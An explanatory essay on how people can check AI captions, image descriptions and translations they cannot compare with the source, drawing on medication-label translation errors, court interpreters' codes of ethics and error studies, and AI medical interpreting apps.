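# Overseeing AI output when the person relying on it cannot check it

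## Relying on an output without access to its source

Many people now get captions, photo descriptions and translations from AI systems, and many of them cannot compare the result with the original. A deaf viewer cannot hear the speech behind a caption, and a blind person cannot see the photo an app has described. A patient who reads only Spanish cannot read the original of an instruction translated for them. All of them can act on the output or refuse it, but to check it they need something other than a direct comparison.

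Suppose a doctor writes a discharge sheet in English telling a patient to inject liraglutide, a diabetes drug, once a day. The hospital uses software to translate the sheet into Spanish, and the patient's copy says to take one injection three times a day. *Lost in Translation* (2024), a notice on a medication-safety website for consumers, describes a pharmacy computer that made the same error when it translated "inject once daily as directed" for a Spanish label. The pharmacy dispensed the prescription several times before anyone noticed.

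The doctor knows that once a day is right but cannot read the Spanish. An attentive doctor might still notice that the real label happened to contain the digit 3 ("3 veces al dia") where the English had no digit. The patient can read the Spanish, but the instruction looks ordinary because many medicines are taken three times a day. A bilingual reader with no medical training would find the error in seconds by comparing the two sheets, but with only the Spanish sheet would know no more than the patient.

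The *source* is the speech, image or text that the output should convey, in this case the English sheet. The *ground truth* is what the source says or shows, here "once a day", even if that is medically wrong. If the doctor had typed "three times a day" by mistake, a translation that kept the mistake would count as correct, and the error would be the doctor's. The *relying person* is whoever acts on the output and either has no access to the source or cannot read the output. This includes both the patient and the doctor who signs the Spanish sheet and hands it over.

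A *silent error* leaves the output fluent and plausible, so that nothing in it signals a fault. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) includes errors that vary in how easily a reader could notice them. One translation told the patient to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English had "changes in sensation". A puzzled patient will probably ask about that. Another replaced "nasogastric tube" with "test tube" in an instruction to check the tube's position before each feeding. A parent with the feeding tube in front of them might or might not work out the meaning. A third left out the line about taking rescue medication when feeling unwell, and a reader who had only the translation would see no sign that anything was missing.

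Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) note in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that clumsy wording tends to lower readers' trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does, even though wrong meaning can mislead them more when they act on it.

### Access and skill

A blind person asks an app to read the strength printed on a medicine box, and the app answers "8mg" when the printed strength is "6mg". *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) uses this error to illustrate how AI image descriptions go wrong. Such errors are hard for blind users to spot because they lack access to the source. The judgment itself is easy, and this user could make it if they could see the box.

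By contrast, a layperson with a forty-page mathematical proof can see every line but lacks the skill to tell whether the proof holds.

People who lack access to a source need different help from people who lack the expertise to judge it. A neighbour or a shop assistant can give a blind person access in a few seconds, with no special knowledge, whereas a second layperson adds very little to the first one's reading of a proof. Where only access is missing, somebody can usually establish the ground truth, but getting their help takes time or money, or they are not there to ask.

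It makes more sense to count the patient's language barrier as a lack of access than as a lack of skill, even though the English sheet may well be in the same envelope and reading English is a skill in the ordinary sense. The patient understands the difference between one injection a day and three, and needs a way to read the text rather than better judgment about what it says. Access also comes in degrees, since some viewers of captions hear part of the speech and some patients know enough English to recognise "once".

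AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of supervising work that one cannot judge directly. Their definitions tend to focus on a gap in ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. Experimenters have often imitated this gap by restricting access instead, asking a judge questions about a text the judge cannot see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls this design "information asymmetric" and distinguishes it from a "capability asymmetric" one, in which the judge is a weaker model.

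### The sending side and the receiving side

The doctor and the patient both rely on a translation that neither can check, one as the writer and the other as the reader. Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, call the writer's situation "outbound translation", in which an author produces a message in a language they do not know, for example to fill in a foreign form. They call the reader's situation "gisting", in which a reader uses a translation to get the rough meaning of a foreign text. Each party knows only their own language in both cases, but the author has to get the meaning right in outbound translation, and the reader does in gisting.

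The same split applies beyond translation. The *sending side* has the source but cannot read the output, while the *receiving side* can read the output but cannot access the source. Deaf viewers of captions are on the receiving side. So are blind users of image descriptions, who cannot see what a photo shows even when they took it themselves and have the file on their phone. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes someone on the sending side, an English speaker who wants to pass official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. In a translated conversation, people change sides with every turn.

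The sender and the recipient of a translated message can make different checks. The sender knows what the message should say, so they can compare it with anything that brings the output back into their own language, such as a backtranslation (a translation of the translation). They can also reword a sentence and try again, or decide not to send it. But a sender who cannot read the output gets no warning of nearly any error in it, even when the wording is odd. An English-speaking doctor would miss "changes in poetry" in the translation as easily as a wrong dose.

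The receiver would notice the poetry at once. They have the output, their knowledge of the situation and a sense of what is likely, and they can ask questions. Backtranslation would not help them, because it would turn the patient's Spanish sheet into English, which the patient cannot read, and the patient would still have nothing to compare it with.

Sometimes the person relying on an output and the person who knows its source can check it together, even though neither could alone. *Lost in Translation* advises patients to repeat back to the pharmacist how they plan to take the medicine, through an interpreter if possible. The pharmacist can then compare what the patient understood with the prescription. This requires contact between the two people and a more reliable way to communicate than the one that failed, and a viewer watching live captions at home has neither.

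### What can stand in for a direct check

In a *proxy check*, the person relying on an output tests something they can judge instead of comparing the output with its source. *More than TWO could be a clue!*, another notice for consumers, describes a case that doesn't involve translation. A woman was caring for her father, who had been prescribed concentrated liquid morphine. The label gave a maximum dose of 7.5 mL, and the pharmacy had supplied a 1 mL syringe. She worked out that the maximum dose would take eight syringes, thought this seemed far too many, and called the pharmacist, who confirmed the error. The maximum should have been 0.75 mL. She could catch the error without seeing the prescription because she knew something about syringes and the error was tenfold. If the label had been wrong by a fifth, one syringe would still have held the dose and she would have had no reason to call.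 Three injections a day of a diabetes drug might well pass this kind of test too.

A *confidence display* is a mark, number or phrase that shows the user how sure the system is of its output. The most familiar one is the weather forecast's "70 percent chance of rain". An image description can include a similar phrase, such as "there's a 20% chance I could be wrong", which Chen and colleagues quote. Such a number is useful only if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs, so it should rain on about seven of every ten days with a 70 percent forecast. The number also describes the system's confidence, not what the source says. If the translation software is confident about a mistaken "three times a day", the display won't warn the patient and may well reassure them.

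A *secondary monitor* is a second person or model that watches the output and can flag or correct errors. For example, a bilingual daughter might sit in on her mother's medical appointment and interrupt when the interpreter gets the dose wrong. She can catch the error because she hears both the doctor's English and the interpreter's Spanish. If she heard only the Spanish, she would be making a proxy check. Her mother now depends on her, and her English may also have gaps. The mother would depend on a model in the same way, but it would be harder to know where its gaps are.

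### Counting what a check catches

In this invented example, a monitor checks 100 translated sentences, 10 of which contain an error. It flags 12 sentences. The reader rejects every flagged sentence and accepts the rest.

| | Sentence is wrong | Sentence is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the reader rejects it | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged, and the reader accepts it | 2 | 86 | 88 |
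| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real errors, here 8 of 12, or 67 percent. *Recall* is the share of real errors that get flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. A monitor that flags every sentence has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of 10 percent, and users won't tolerate it for long. Overall accuracy is less informative. This monitor classifies 94 of 100 sentences correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly.

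Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the translation software improves, so that only 10 sentences in 1,000 are wrong, while the monitor stays as good as before. The monitor still catches 8 of the 10 errors. It also still wrongly flags 4 in every 90 correct sentences, which now means 44 false alarms among the 990 correct sentences. Precision drops to 8 of 52 flags, about 15 percent. As the software improves and the monitor doesn't, a larger share of flags are false alarms, which is likely to teach people to ignore them.

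None of these figures reflects how much harm each error does. Even at 80 percent recall, the patient could be harmed if one of the two missed sentences gives the dose.

The same table shows how the reader relied on the output. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, which the reader did 86 + 8 = 94 times. *Over-reliance* means accepting incorrect output, which the reader did twice. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct output, which the reader did four times. With the same monitor, a reader who ignored the flags and accepted every sentence would over-rely ten times.

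Not all researchers count over-reliance this way. Ki and colleagues count cases where a participant switches from a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing feedback. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has a similar measure for people who abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. Neither definition includes someone who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong, so the numbers from different studies can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

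A deeper objection to the simple definition is that it judges an acceptance by how the output turned out, which the person could not know when they decided. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) instead defines reliance as appropriate when the person defers to an AI system that they should expect to do better than they would. This seems fairer to the person, but it gives little guidance to someone with no access to the source. A patient's own guess at what the English sheet says will nearly always be worse than the translation, so under this definition they should accept almost everything. Their real alternative is to ask an interpreter or wait, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

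### A human in the loop who cannot see the error

The usual safeguard for automated output is a human "in the loop", a person who approves each decision before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, because reviewers lack the time and attention to check each decision. More time would not help a reviewer who lacks access to the source, because they still could not check the output against it.

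*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for a person to be an effective overseer. They need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), control over their own actions, and the right intentions. A pharmacist who checks Spanish labels but reads only English lacks the knowledge. They can hold back any label, they are awake and careful, and they want the patient to be safe, but they don't know which label to hold back.

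Training people to be more suspicious does not enable them to check an output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, asks that overseers remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on output. A pharmacist who followed this advice could distrust all the labels equally and send every one to a translator. That would be a good policy, but the translator would then be doing the checking.

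The pharmacist can still spot a stray digit or have the patient repeat the instructions back through an interpreter. But their approval looks like a fuller check than it is. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. A patient who believes the pharmacist has checked the Spanish has less reason to ask about it.

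Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010) describes a survey of pharmacies in the Bronx, New York. Nearly all of them said that their pharmacists checked translated labels for accuracy, but most of those pharmacists were not fluent in Spanish. One error it reports is "once a day" becoming "eleven times a day", since "once" is Spanish for eleven. If the software leaves the word untranslated, an English-speaking pharmacist checking the label will see the same word the doctor wrote and may miss the error. Reuters mentions a man who was meant to take two blood pressure medicines once a day and took eleven pills of each.

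## Interpreters' codes of ethics and how courts catch interpreting errors

Courts relied on interpreting they could not check long before translation software existed. When a Spanish-speaking witness testifies in a US court, the judge, the jury and usually the lawyers cannot tell whether the interpreter's English matches the witness's Spanish, and the witness cannot tell whether the Spanish questions match the English ones. In its manual *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters*, California Courts reminds interpreters that they may be the only bilingual person in the courtroom.

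Interpreters' codes of ethics place duties on the interpreter because nobody else can compare the two languages. To catch errors, courts add other bilingual people and, sometimes, recordings. In Washington State the code is a court rule, *Rule 11.2. Code of Conduct for Court Interpreters* (2019), and an interpreter who breaks it can face discipline. Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) is a manual on how to follow the rule, with sample sentences to use in front of a judge. These documents set out what interpreters should do, but there is much less evidence about how often interpreters follow them.

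### What the codes require of interpreters

Interpreters must convey everything a speaker says. Washington's rule requires the closest natural equivalent, with no additions, omissions or explanations. The manual applies this even to small details. If a lawyer asks how many people were there and the witness answers "five", the interpreter may not say "there were five of us". The interpreter also may not change "uh-huh" to "yes", and must keep false starts, swearing and answers that make no sense.

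When jurors cannot understand a witness, they judge the witness by the interpreter's English. An interpreter who tidied up a confused answer would make the witness sound surer than they were and remove the hesitation that might have prompted a lawyer to ask another question. Completeness also matters because listeners cannot tell when the interpreter has left out a sentence.

For sign language interpreters, accuracy includes facial expressions and body movement, which are part of the language. Under Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary*, these interpreters should make sure people in the courtroom do not mistake such expressions and movements for the interpreter's own reactions. Spoken-language interpreters tone down emotion instead. If a witness weeps, the interpreter can sound sad but should not weep, since the jury can see the witness.

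Interpreters' duty to correct their own errors makes up for listeners' inability to notice them. Washington's rule requires interpreters to correct substantive errors, which the manual defines as ones that may affect the outcome, as soon as possible. Nevada's commentary covers any error the interpreter discovers during the proceeding. Delay does extra damage because lawyers base their next questions on the wrong answer. When interpreters in Washington misspeak and start again, they first say "interpreter correction" so that the jury does not think the witness changed the answer. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, which publishes US standards for medical interpreters, and the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf also expect interpreters to correct their errors.

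Fluent English can also hide an interpreter's lack of competence, so interpreters have to report their own limits. In Washington, they may not knowingly accept an assignment beyond their skill, and if doubts about their ability arise during one, they must immediately tell the court and all the parties.

Interpreters must also disclose when a single word is ambiguous. California's manual gives the example of a witness who says "pinzas", which can mean tweezers, pliers, forceps or clothespins. The interpreter should spell the word for the record, explain that it has several meanings and let the judge decide who will ask the witness which one they meant. Guessing would hide the ambiguity from the court. Interpreters in Washington may not offer two versions either, because the jury might think that the witness had hesitated between them. If a judge orders an interpreter to interpret a recording,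 such as a 911 call, on the spot, the interpreter should comply but state on the record that they cannot guarantee accuracy.

Noise, fast speech and tiredness can make an interpretation less accurate without making it sound worse. A judge may hear a lawyer clearly while the interpreter, whispering to the defendant across the room, misses part of the sentence. In Nevada, interpreters must notify the court when they cannot hear, when several people talk at once or when someone speaks too fast. They should also ask for breaks to prevent fatigue. In May 2026, the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT) published guidelines that include a written "notice of reservation". Interpreters can hand it to the judge when they believe they can no longer interpret accurately, and it becomes part of the record.

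A judge who knows no Spanish cannot tell whether an interpreter deliberately slanted an answer, but can find out whether the interpreter is the defendant's cousin. Rules on impartiality deal with slanting indirectly, by addressing conflicts of interest. Under Nevada's commentary, interpreters must disclose whether they are a friend or relative of a party, have money at stake or have worked for the police on the same case. Their fee may never depend on the result. These rules are a proxy for checking the interpretation itself, and they do not help detect honest mistakes.

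Finally, interpreters must accept challenges to their work politely. This allows anyone in the room who has some knowledge of the original testimony to point out a possible error. California's manual says that people who are not under the pressure of interpreting can easily notice mistakes. Sometimes the challenger is a lawyer who prepared the witness and may know no Spanish, but is comparing the English with the answer they expected. This catches some real errors but also raises false alarms because, as Washington Courts notes, the witness may simply have given a different answer.

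### How other people check the interpreter

Certification tests an interpreter's accuracy before the hearing. Many US states use an oral exam from the National Center for State Courts, in which candidates interpret prepared scripts and bilingual raters count how many preselected words and phrases they convey correctly. The usual pass mark is 70 percent on each part, so a candidate can pass after getting 30 percent of the scored words and phrases wrong. A judge who doesn't know the language can confirm that an interpreter is certified, but the credential only shows how well the interpreter did on the day of the exam.

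In *team interpreting*, two interpreters take turns. While one interprets, the other, called the support interpreter, writes down names and numbers, looks up terms, and listens to both languages to check the interpretation against the original speech. NAJIT asks the support interpreter to step in when the active interpreter makes a significant error or leaves out or adds something critical. Small errors will get through by design, because stopping the hearing for each one would take too long.

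NAJIT wants a team of interpreters for any legal proceeding that may involve more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, in which the interpreter talks while the speaker is still speaking. For consecutive interpreting, in which the speaker pauses for the interpreter, the threshold is 60 minutes. Washington's requirement starts at one hour for simultaneous interpreting and two hours for consecutive. Sign language interpreters have treated teams as standard for decades, but NAJIT reports that a significant number of US courts still have no consistent policy for spoken languages.

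A party can also hire a *check interpreter*, who sits with its lawyer and listens to the official interpreter. Similarly, if an interpreter sitting beside the defendant hears a colleague at the witness stand make a serious mistake, California's manual suggests quietly telling the defendant's lawyer, who can then decide whether and how to raise it. A party has a strong incentive to find errors that hurt its case, but an equally strong incentive to keep quiet about those that help it. The support interpreter in a team works for the court and has no such reason to stay silent. NAJIT opposes replacing the team with separate interpreters for each party, partly because this threatens neutrality.

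When someone challenges an interpretation, the judge normally hears the dispute at the bench or without the jury present. The interpreter either accepts the correction and changes the record or stands by the original version and may explain why. In California the judge makes the final decision, but a judge who doesn't know the language has little basis for making it. NAJIT's *Team Interpreting in Court-Related Proceedings* (2016) notes that an interpreter working alone is the only qualified language expert present, and so ends up judging their own alleged mistake. A second interpreter who has been listening throughout can give the judge another informed opinion.

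With a recording of the original speech, anyone who speaks both languages could later compare it with the interpretation at their own pace. Many courts have no such recording. According to California's manual, the court reporter, who produces the official transcript, generally listens only for the interpreter's voice.

### From a wrong word to a corrected record

California's manual gives a sample correction that changes "the crack of thunder" to "the crack of a gunshot". In an invented example of how such an error could arise, a prosecutor in a shooting trial asks a witness what he heard that night, and he answers, "Oí un trueno." The Spanish word "trueno" usually means thunder, but it can also mean the bang of a gun. The interpreter says, "I heard a crack of thunder," and the court reporter types it. Someone who knows only English would take this as an ordinary answer about the weather.

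The support interpreter knows the second meaning and thinks it fits the question better. She waits a moment to see whether her colleague or one of the lawyers will react. When nobody does, she raises her hand and asks the judge for permission to confer. She doesn't announce an error, because the two interpreters may find there was none.

The interpreters whisper, agree that the word is ambiguous and ask the judge to let them clarify it with the witness. He says he meant a shot. The active interpreter then states for the record that "a crack of thunder" in the earlier answer should have been "a gunshot". The transcript shows the original version, the question to the witness and the correction. The jury has heard the correction within a minute or two of the mistake.

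An interpreter working alone might still catch the mistake. If the witness went on to describe smoke coming from a pistol, the interpreter would probably realise what "trueno" had meant and could then correct the record. But if the witness moved on to what he did next, his later answers might not reveal the mistake.

Suppose nobody notices, and the court keeps a record of only the English. A year later the same witness testifies at a second hearing through a different interpreter, who correctly says "gunshot". The defence lawyer reads out the old transcript and asks why the witness has changed his story from thunder to a gunshot. The first interpreter's error now looks like a contradiction by the witness, who cannot read the transcript and may not understand what he is supposed to have said.

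The witness can insist that he used the same word both times, but nobody can check. If the prosecution hires an expert in Spanish, the expert can examine only an English transcript, which reads well. With an audio recording, the expert would hear "trueno" in seconds. The recording would show the court that the witness had not contradicted himself, though it would not prove which meaning he had in mind.

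Interpreting for Deaf witnesses is harder to check afterward because, as NAJIT notes, audio recordings capture the interpreter's voice but not the witness's signing. Unless the court also records video, the support interpreter is the last person who can compare the signing with the English.

### How many errors interpreters make

Researchers have measured interpreting errors mostly in medicine, by recording visits and comparing the two languages in the transcripts afterwards.

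Flores and colleagues carried out two of the best-known studies. One, *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters* (2003), found about 31 errors per visit in recordings made over seven months at a hospital outpatient clinic. Every recorded visit had a Spanish interpreter of some kind. According to Flores's figures in *Interpreter errors are common*, a trade press report on the study, 63 percent of the errors could have had clinical consequences, an average of 19 per visit, with a range of 5 to 49.

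Their 2012 study covered 57 visits to the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters took part in 20 visits, *ad hoc* interpreters (untrained people such as relatives or members of staff) took part in 27, and 10 had no interpreter. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, of which 18 percent had potential clinical consequences. In a summary for Physician's Weekly, Flores gives the example of mistaking tablespoons for teaspoons of medicine, which would triple the dose. The table combines the study's main results with the breakdown by type of error in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a literature review.

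| | Professional interpreter | Ad hoc interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of errors with potential clinical consequences | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| "False fluency" (such as invented words) | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

By this measure, having an ad hoc interpreter was no better than having none. The professionals did better on every line of the table, but the gap was much wider for false fluency than for omissions. Listeners can often catch an invented word but not an omission, and omissions were still the most common of those errors among professionals. Training seems to remove more of the errors that a patient might have caught anyway.

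These percentages describe the mix of errors each group made, not the number. Medical Xpress (2015), reporting on a study of Spanish-speaking patients, wrote that errors may be more than twice as common with untrained interpreters. The risk was lower with professionals, whether they worked in person or by video.

The two Flores studies also show how much the results depend on who rates the errors. The number of errors per visit was almost the same, about 31 in the first study and 33 in the second, but the share with potential consequences fell from 63 percent to 18 percent, or from 19 per visit to about 6. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, an emergency department study whose raters judged about half of all errors important, attributes the difference to the kinds of ad hoc interpreter in each study. That may be part of the reason, but different ideas of what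 could harm a patient would have the same effect. Comparing groups within one study is safer than quoting either percentage as the error rate of interpreters.

In the 2012 study, professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, against 33 for those with less, and 2 percent of their errors had potential consequences, against 12 percent. Years of experience made no significant difference. The study included only 20 visits with professional interpreters, and the link with training is only an association, since people who complete long training may differ in other ways. But the result is plausible, because interpreters whose clients cannot check the output rarely hear about their mistakes. Years of practice may therefore teach them little, whereas a teacher who knows both languages can point the mistakes out.

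All of these figures come from clinics. Court interpreters work under different rules and are often certified, and their error rates could be higher or lower.

### The evidence on fatigue

The case for team interpreting rests largely on *Prolonged turns in interpreting*, a 1998 pilot study by Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac. It measured output quality and stress in experienced conference interpreters as they did simultaneous interpreting for much longer than usual. Washington Courts reproduces the study's count of meaning errors for each 15-minute period.

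| Minutes elapsed | 0–15 | 15–30 | 30–45 | 45–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of meaning | 11 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

That is 83 errors in an hour, about two thirds of them in the second half. At the first quarter's rate, the total would have been 44. Errors were already rising in the second quarter, so performance does not drop suddenly at 30 minutes, the limit NAJIT recommends. Washington's manual advises switching every 15 minutes, which fits the numbers better, but the state's rule allows one interpreter to work for a full hour before it requires a second.

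The study was a pilot, so the exact counts could easily differ with other interpreters or another speech. It also tested simultaneous interpreting, while interpreters usually work consecutively for witness testimony, the part of the interpretation that goes into the official record. NAJIT acknowledges that research on fatigue has concentrated on simultaneous work and argues that fatigue must set in during consecutive work too. That is plausible, but the pauses in consecutive work could well slow it down.

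Working remotely seems to make fatigue worse. *Remote interpreting* (Moser-Mercer, 2003) reports a controlled experiment in which interpreters tired more quickly, and the quality of their work fell sooner, when they were not in the room. Courts that cannot find two interpreters locally may still have to use remote interpreters, and NAJIT suggests pairing one in the courtroom with a remote one when nobody else is available.

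The fatigue research shows why interpreters should take turns, but not how well the support interpreter catches errors, which is the other reason for using teams. NAJIT's 2026 guidelines cite no count of errors that a second interpreter caught or missed. The Flores studies mainly measured the number, type and potential consequences of errors, not how many anyone corrected during the visit. A court that adopted every recommendation would have good reason to expect fewer errors, but it would not know what share of the remaining ones reached the jury.

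### Errors the interpreter does not notice

Interpreters can correct only the errors they notice and disclose only the doubts they have. Critics can reasonably object that codes of ethics therefore fail in the worst cases, when the interpreter is wrong and confident. The fatigue study supports this objection because, according to Washington Courts, its interpreters began making errors well before they became aware of them. NAJIT also lists self-monitoring among the first abilities a tired interpreter loses.

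Interpreters notice many of their own omissions. Napier (2004) studied ten interpreters working between English and Auslan, the sign language of Australia, as they interpreted a university lecture. In interviews afterwards, they watched their recordings and explained what they had left out and why. Napier identified five kinds of omission, four conscious and one unconscious. Some conscious omissions were strategic, such as dropping a phrase to make the message clearer. In others, the interpreter knew that something had been lost. A duty to correct can cover the conscious omissions, but it still depends on the interpreter speaking up.

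Admitting an error is awkward for an interpreter because it interrupts the judge and reveals a mistake that nobody else in the room could have detected. Washington's manual suggests that some interpreters agree to work alone for long periods out of vanity or fear of losing assignments, and the same motives could easily keep someone quiet about an error. NAJIT tries to make corrections easier by having interpreters make them in the name of the team, so the judge hears "the interpreter team would like to make a correction" without learning which of the two was wrong. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty, but it doesn't help an interpreter who works alone.

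A second interpreter is only a partial safeguard against unnoticed errors. In a 1995 classroom experiment by Gile, a researcher on interpreting, students with excellent comprehension of both languages listened for errors in a consecutive interpretation. They missed some, including ones they agreed were flagrant once someone pointed them out. Some students also reported errors that the transcript showed the interpreter had not made. One likely reason is that listeners forget the exact wording of a sentence after about a second and remember only the general meaning, so they can miss small changes. A support interpreter has more training than these students but the same kind of memory, and is also looking up terms and writing down numbers.

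Two interpreters will tend to miss different things. When Gile had interpreters work through the same speech twice, they made new errors the second time in passages they had interpreted correctly the first time. This suggests that many errors come from momentary overload rather than difficult wording, and a resting colleague is unlikely to be overloaded at the same moment. But a second interpreter won't catch errors that come from a gap in knowledge they both share. If both learned their Spanish in a place where "trueno" only means thunder, neither will notice when a witness uses it to mean something else.

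Some of the duties don't depend on anyone noticing an error. When an interpreter asks for a break after 30 minutes, the judge can check the time. Anyone in the room can hear two lawyers talking at once. Fixed time limits are probably the best idea in the codes, because tired interpreters are bad at judging when they need a break, and a fixed limit means they don't have to.

So the objection is right about the duty to correct, but it is much weaker against a well-run courtroom, which has trained interpreters, a second listener, time limits and a recording of the original speech. Few doctors' offices have all of these. A medical interpreter usually works alone, nobody records the conversation, and the patient leaves relying on whatever the interpreter said.

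Often there is no professional interpreter to whom a code of ethics could apply. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, a review, cites figures from before certification standards appeared in the mid-1990s. Professionals interpreted in 15 percent of US medical encounters with patients who needed language help, ad hoc interpreters did so in 39 percent, and 46 percent of the patients got no help. The use of ad hoc interpreters has since declined. But *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* describes an Australian study of 78 emergency visits by 34 patients with limited English, in which staff recorded an interpreter only once. Staff may have used interpreters without recording it. If they did, nobody reading the file later could tell who had interpreted or whether that person had any training.

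## AI interpreting in clinics and courts

A clinic that cannot get an interpreter can use an app that translates speech aloud. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, estimate that ten minutes of conversation through their app costs 3 or 4 cents, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. Doctors and patients cannot check the app's translation, just as they could not check a human interpreter's, but with the app they also lack the safeguards of a sworn oath and a licence that can be revoked.

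### How an error becomes fluent speech

Most systems are a chain of programs. One turns the doctor's speech into English text, a second translates the text into Spanish, and a third reads the Spanish aloud. LingualAI, the UTHealth Houston app that Singh and colleagues tested, also uses the earlier conversation and a list of medical terms to refine the English text before translating it.

Suppose a doctor on a noisy ward says "take fifteen milligrams" and the speech recogniser writes "fifty". The recogniser may have rated the two words almost equally likely, but it typically passes on only its best guess. The translation program receives a normal English sentence and translates it correctly, and the synthetic voice reads out "cincuenta miligramos" in the same tone as everything else. A human interpreter who had not heard the number clearly would probably have asked the doctor to repeat it.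 Hlavac (2025), in *AUSIT Position Statement on the use of machine translation (MT), machine interpreting*, written for the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT), warns that later stages can amplify earlier errors.

LingualAI shows the transcript on screen, so this doctor could catch the mistake by reading it. If the translation program had made the mistake instead, the English transcript would be correct and might even reassure the doctor. Some newer products, such as Meta's SeamlessM4T, are designed to avoid the weaknesses of the chain. A model that translates speech directly into speech does not have to reduce the original to one written version. But if it produces no transcript, the doctor loses the only part of the process they could read.

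In conversation, a mistranslated question can also make a truthful answer misleading. A doctor asks, "Does it hurt when you breathe?" and the app asks in Spanish whether the patient has trouble breathing. She truthfully says no. The app translates her answer correctly, and the doctor writes down that breathing causes no pain. The doctor and patient could find the error by comparing the question the doctor asked with the one she heard, but neither has any reason to do so.

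### Which of the interpreter's duties software can perform

Software meets some of an interpreter's duties easily. It does not tire after 30 minutes, and it is not related to the people it interprets for. It can ask a speaker to repeat something when the sound is poor. LingualAI's designers meant it to monitor its own confidence and bring in a certified interpreter when confidence is low, though their study did not test this.

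Lopez Vera (2026) argues in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* that translation models are not designed to detect when they are likely to fail, and calls their steady delivery a "confidence illusion". Both accounts could be right, because a recogniser can measure the effects of noise in a recording, but a model that has learned the wrong meaning of a word may assign high confidence to that meaning every time it uses the word.

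Large language models often fail in the duty to admit their limits when they work with rare languages. An interpreter who speaks no Rohingya will decline the job. According to Hlavac, a large language model asked for Rohingya or Warlpiri will often produce text that looks like a translation but that a speaker of the language may find inaccurate or even nonsensical.

Court interpreters must also disclose ambiguous words and correct earlier mistakes. An app that hears the Spanish word "pinzas" will normally choose "pliers" or "tweezers" without mentioning the other meaning. A model that keeps the whole conversation in memory could in principle correct "pliers" to "tweezers" when the witness later mentions eyebrows. But the recent evaluations mostly score separate passages or lines, so they provide little evidence of whether any system does this.

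Software may also tidy speech, for example by removing "um" from a transcript. This is useful in a clinic, where such fillers are not needed, but court codes forbid it. Lopez Vera warns that literal translation can turn cautious advice into a definite statement, and Hlavac reports that machine interpreting does not reproduce tone or emphasis.

It is also unclear who answers for an error. Courts can discipline a human interpreter, and clients can hold one liable. Hlavac notes that no AI system takes responsibility for its output, and thinks the organisation using it would probably be liable. A clinician at Aliados Health, a network of Californian clinics, said of AI tools, "If you sign it, it's your responsibility." This responsibility gives clinicians a reason to be careful, but they still have no way to find errors.

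### Guidance and law

The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force, a group of interpreters' organisations, language companies and researchers, published guidance in June 2024. Its announcement, *First-of-Its-Kind Ethical AI Guidance for Interpreting* (2024), lists five principles: user autonomy, safety and wellbeing, transparency, human oversight, and privacy and security.

The task force's slides, *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), set out how to choose an interpreter for a particular conversation. A human interprets any conversation that is not low risk. AI can interpret a low-risk conversation if it is simple. If it is complex, AI can interpret under human oversight, provided the AI can handle the content.

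Using an app for low-risk conversations and a human interpreter for riskier ones is sensible, but somebody has to judge the risk before the conversation starts. A patient who calls to move an appointment may mention that her chest has felt tight since Sunday. The receptionist should then switch to a human interpreter, but will know to do so only if the app translates the remark correctly.

In August 2025 the SAFE AI Task Force and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (CoSET) released the first part of a toolkit for evaluating AI interpreting systems, according to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*. It contains five sets of checklists for organisations thinking of buying one, MultiLingual reports in an article on the release. The checklists include a method for scoring risk and deciding when to hand over to a person, and contract terms that require a pilot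 and human backup.

A pilot will reveal translation errors only if someone bilingual checks the results. The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (2024) asks buyers how they will track interpreting errors, which may be the hardest of its questions for a small clinic to answer.

AUSIT's statement of November 2025 sets out six levels of human involvement, from an interpreter working without AI to AI working without an interpreter. It also requires providers to tell users that AI is being used, let them refuse it without penalty and let them switch to a human at any time. The right to switch helps a patient who is confused, but a patient who is sure of the wrong dose will not think to use it.

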